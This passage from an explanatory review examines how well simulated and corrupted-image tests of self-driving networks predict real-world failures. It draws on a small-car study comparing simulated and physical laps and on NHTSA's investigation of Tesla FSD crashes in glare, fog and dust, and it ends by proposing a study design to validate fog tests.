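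The team tested DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, training each model once on 30 simulated laps and once on 30 physical laps, which gave six networks. Because the training data differed, a difference between the two cars can come from the training as well as from the images or the mechanics. All six networks completed 50 laps without leaving the track.

Only the simulator records the car's exact position. To estimate the physical car's sideways position, the team used a CycleGAN to make simulator images look real, then trained another network on those images. To check the estimates, they placed the physical car by hand at known positions and took 6,638 images. The average error was 2.3 centimetres.

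For all three models, the distribution of steering angles over the 50 laps did not differ significantly between the simulated and physical cars. The cars' sideways positions did differ significantly, with a large effect for Chauffeur, a small one for DAVE-2 and a negligible one for Epoch. The physical car drove less smoothly and corrected its steering more often. Stocco and colleagues suggest that this is because real images are noisier and the wheels respond to commands with a delay.

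The match in steering angles is weaker evidence of the simulator's accuracy than it seems. A distribution ignores order, so steering left and then right gives the same distribution as steering right and then left. Any car that completes this lap also has to take the same four bends, which tends to make the distributions similar. A tester who compared only the steering angles would have concluded that the simulator was accurate, even though the cars took different paths.

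### How failures changed on the physical car

The team then altered the camera images while the cars drove. They used 19 corruptions at five strengths with three models, for 285 laps per car. Software added the corruptions to the physical car's camera images, so neither car drove in real fog or rain.

| Result with corrupted images | Simulated car | Physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the track | 88 | 79 |
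| Left the track but returned | 45 | 15 |
| Left the track for good | 152 | 191 |

Stocco and colleagues report that failures were more frequent and more severe on the physical car, but the evidence for greater severity is stronger. Laps with any failure rose only from 197 in simulation to 206 on the physical car, and with Epoch they fell from 77 to 72. The simulated car returned to the track in 23% of its failed laps, compared with 7% for the physical car, so the simulator was least accurate about whether a car could recover.

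The gap also depended on the type of corruption. The next table counts the laps on which the car left the track for good.

| Corruption | Laps per car | Simulated car | Physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 75 | 36 | 57 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 21 | 36 |
| Noise | 60 | 39 | 41 |
| Compression, pixelation and distortion | 45 | 6 | 8 |
| Fog, frost, snow and rain | 60 | 50 | 49 |

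Blur and lighting account for 36 of the 39 additional laps. Real camera images already contain some blur and uneven light, so the same corruption may have left the model with less usable detail. The two cars' results for weather corruptions match closely, but both failed on nearly every lap, so these laps could show little difference between them.

The team also compared the physical and simulated cars in each setting, using a severity score that combines the type of failure with how early in the lap it happened. The score was the same for both cars in 58% of the settings, worse for the physical car in 27% and worse for the simulated car in 15%. Each car drove only one lap per setting. Two laps by the same physical car might also have differed, so some of the mismatches may be due to chance.

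Adversarial images produced the opposite result, with more failures in simulation than on the physical car. Stocco and colleagues calculated a fixed pattern that pushes the steering to one side and added it to the camera images. Across 36 settings, the simulated car failed 32 times and the physical car 22 times. Chauffeur failed in eight of its 12 simulated laps and in none of its physical ones. The researchers think natural variation in real images disrupts the pattern.

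The researchers conclude that developers can test adversarial images in simulation alone, because no setting was worse on the physical car than in simulation. They base this on a single attack method. More generally, the simulator understated the damage from blur and overstated the damage from adversarial patterns, so testers can't use a single correction factor to translate simulated failures into physical ones.

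### Choosing which tests to repeat

Physical tests take time, so Stocco and colleagues looked for a way to select the simulated tests worth repeating physically. They ran the model many times on each image, with a different random part of the network switched off each time, and measured how much the steering angle varied. A large variation means the model is uncertain.

They applied this to 86 settings that the simulated car had passed. Their rule was to repeat a test on the physical car only if the uncertainty in simulation was above the median.

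| Uncertainty in simulation | Failed on the physical car | Passed on the physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median (repeat) | 21 | 21 |
| Below the median (skip) | 4 | 40 |

Half of the selected tests failed, compared with 9% of the skipped ones. The uncertainty rule found 21 of the 25 failures, while choosing half of the tests at random would have found about 12 or 13. The saving of about 51% reflects only the choice of cut-off, because a cut-off at the median will always skip about half of the tests.

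The paper puts the missed failures at 5%, which is four of all 86 settings. The car left the track for good in all four, and these were 19% of the 21 failures of that kind. The estimate of 13 hours saved also seems too high. The team gives an average of five minutes per physical test, so skipping 44 tests would save less than four hours. (The paper's table of failures lists 92 successful simulated laps instead of 86, so its two tables do not quite match.)

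A tester could use the rule to decide which physical tests to run first. Using it to cancel tests is riskier because the team calculated and evaluated the cut-off on the same settings, with one small car on one track.

### Altered objects beside the road

Researchers can also bring an altered image into the physical world by printing it. DeepBillboard designs patterns for roadside billboards meant to change a model's steering as the car passes. Stocco and colleagues describe it as one of the first studies to generate physical-world tests for driving systems, but they point out that it scores individual predictions without letting the model drive. It therefore tests whether a physical object can mislead the model, but not whether the car would leave its lane.

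Later work on the gap between simulated and real images, including Lambertenghi and Stocco's comparison of 197 matched image pairs, also used small cars indoors. These experiments help identify which effects a simulator leaves out, but they cannot show how large those effects are on a full-size car, which is much heavier and drives outdoors in constantly changing light.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

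Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) performs in poor visibility. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras to detect the road and other vehicles, and the driver must supervise it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* cites four crashes, one of them fatal, as the reason for the investigation, and describes sun glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common.

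When NHTSA ended the preliminary stage on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD either did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

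Tesla introduced software to detect a degraded camera view when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

NHTSA then opened an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) reports that the agency was also checking whether six other crashes were related. The analysis focuses on whether FSD can detect poor visibility and alert the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026).

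These crashes involve a different failure from the one DeepTest and DeepRoad test for. Those tools change the weather in a road image and require the steering angle to stay about the same, so a system could pass with added fog and still hit a slower car hidden by the fog. A more suitable test would start with an image of a car ahead, add fog in steps and require the system to slow down or warn the driver before it can no longer detect the car. DeepRoad's check for unfamiliar camera images is closer to what NHTSA is examining, because it is meant to signal when the car should hand over control.

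### How early a warning has to come

The distance at which a system detects an obstacle determines whether a warning is early enough. The next table assumes a stationary obstacle, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react, and braking at 6 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Braking distance | Braking distance plus reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 72 km/h | 33 m | 63 m |
| 108 km/h | 75 m | 120 m |

In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a driver warned as soon as an obstacle becomes visible can stop from 72 km/h but not from 108 km/h. At the higher speed, the system has to respond to the fog itself, before any obstacle appears. A fog test on stored images can contribute to this calculation if its results give the visibility at which detection fails, rather than just a filter setting such as "fog level 3".

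In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for similar figures. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) requested the greatest distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with the fog density or visibility where known. It also asked how much time passes between an obscured view, its detection, the warning to the driver and the system switching off.

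NHTSA asked Tesla for all tests and simulations related to the suspected defect, and for the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data used to train and test the visibility software. It also asked how often this software had raised correct alarms, raised false ones or missed poor visibility. For each relevant change to FSD, Tesla had to state the expected and actual reductions in the crash rate. Comparing the two would show whether Tesla's predictions before a release matched the results on the road.

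NHTSA set a deadline of 12 August 2026 for the answers, but the public may learn little from them. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all 55 documents posted for the earlier stage either were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

### What the crash counts leave out

Nine crashes are enough to justify an investigation, but calculating a crash rate also requires the distance driven. NHTSA has asked for the distance driven each month with FSD, with other assistance features and by hand. A crash rate for fog would also require the distance driven in fog. NHTSA believes the crash count may be too low, because limitations in Tesla's data and labels prevented the company from identifying crashes consistently.

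Suppose a system drives 1,000 million kilometres and has nine crashes in fog and 200 in other conditions. The numbers are invented.

| Distance driven in fog | Crashes per million km in fog | Crashes per million km elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million km | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 50 million km | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Fog makes a crash more than four times as likely with the shorter distance but makes no clear difference with the longer one. Even a high crash rate in fog would not mean that the system drives worse than people, since human drivers also crash more often in some conditions.

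A crash with FSD engaged also doesn't necessarily mean that the system failed to see something. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in California and hit a parked police car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active at impact or that poor visibility played a part. The following month, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described further cases from heavily redacted federal records. Without information about visibility, a researcher cannot add these crashes to the nine.

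NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility is narrower than the range used in image tests. It covers conditions the vehicle cannot clear, such as airborne dust or light shining into the camera. NHTSA notes that wipers may clear ordinary rain and headlights may deal with darkness, so failures on rainy or dark test images do not correspond directly to any of the nine crashes.

### Following a failure from the image to the road

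None of these studies or investigations links a system's errors on altered images to its failures in real bad weather. Agnihotri and colleagues used real weather, but their networks did not drive. Stocco and colleagues used a physical car, but with digital corruptions. NHTSA investigated crashes on real roads, but did not state in its published findings whether Tesla's earlier tests had predicted them.

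Practitioners regard the problem as important. Song and colleagues asked the carmaker's staff to rate open questions, and how to validate simulations and manage their difference from reality came third, at 4.20 out of 5. The researchers reviewed the literature only for the top two questions. Nearly all the papers they selected are about generating critical scenarios, which gives developers more tests but no evidence that the results hold on a road.

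A study that made the connection would not have to wait for crashes. Chakra (2022), in *Exiting the Simulation*, cites an estimate that automated vehicles might have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. Lane departures and driver takeovers are much more frequent than crashes, so a smaller study could count those:

1. Record a route in clear weather and divide it into short stretches.
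2. Add fog at several visibilities and run the system on the altered images, preferably in a closed loop.
3. Write down which stretches it should fail on, and do not change the software afterwards.
4. Drive the route in real fog with a trained driver ready to take over, and measure the visibility.
5. Compare the results for every stretch, including those that the system passed on the altered images.

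Suppose the route has 100 stretches and the results are as follows.

| | Failed in real fog | Passed in real fog |
|---|---|---|
| Failed with added fog | 12 | 8 |
| Passed with added fog | 8 | 72 |

The system fails in real fog on 60% of the stretches that the test flagged and on 10% of the others, so the test has some predictive value, but it misses 8 of the 20 real failures. The tester should also compare this result with a simpler prediction based on the system's errors in clear weather. If the 20 stretches with the largest clear-weather errors also include 12 of the real failures, adding the fog has not improved the prediction.
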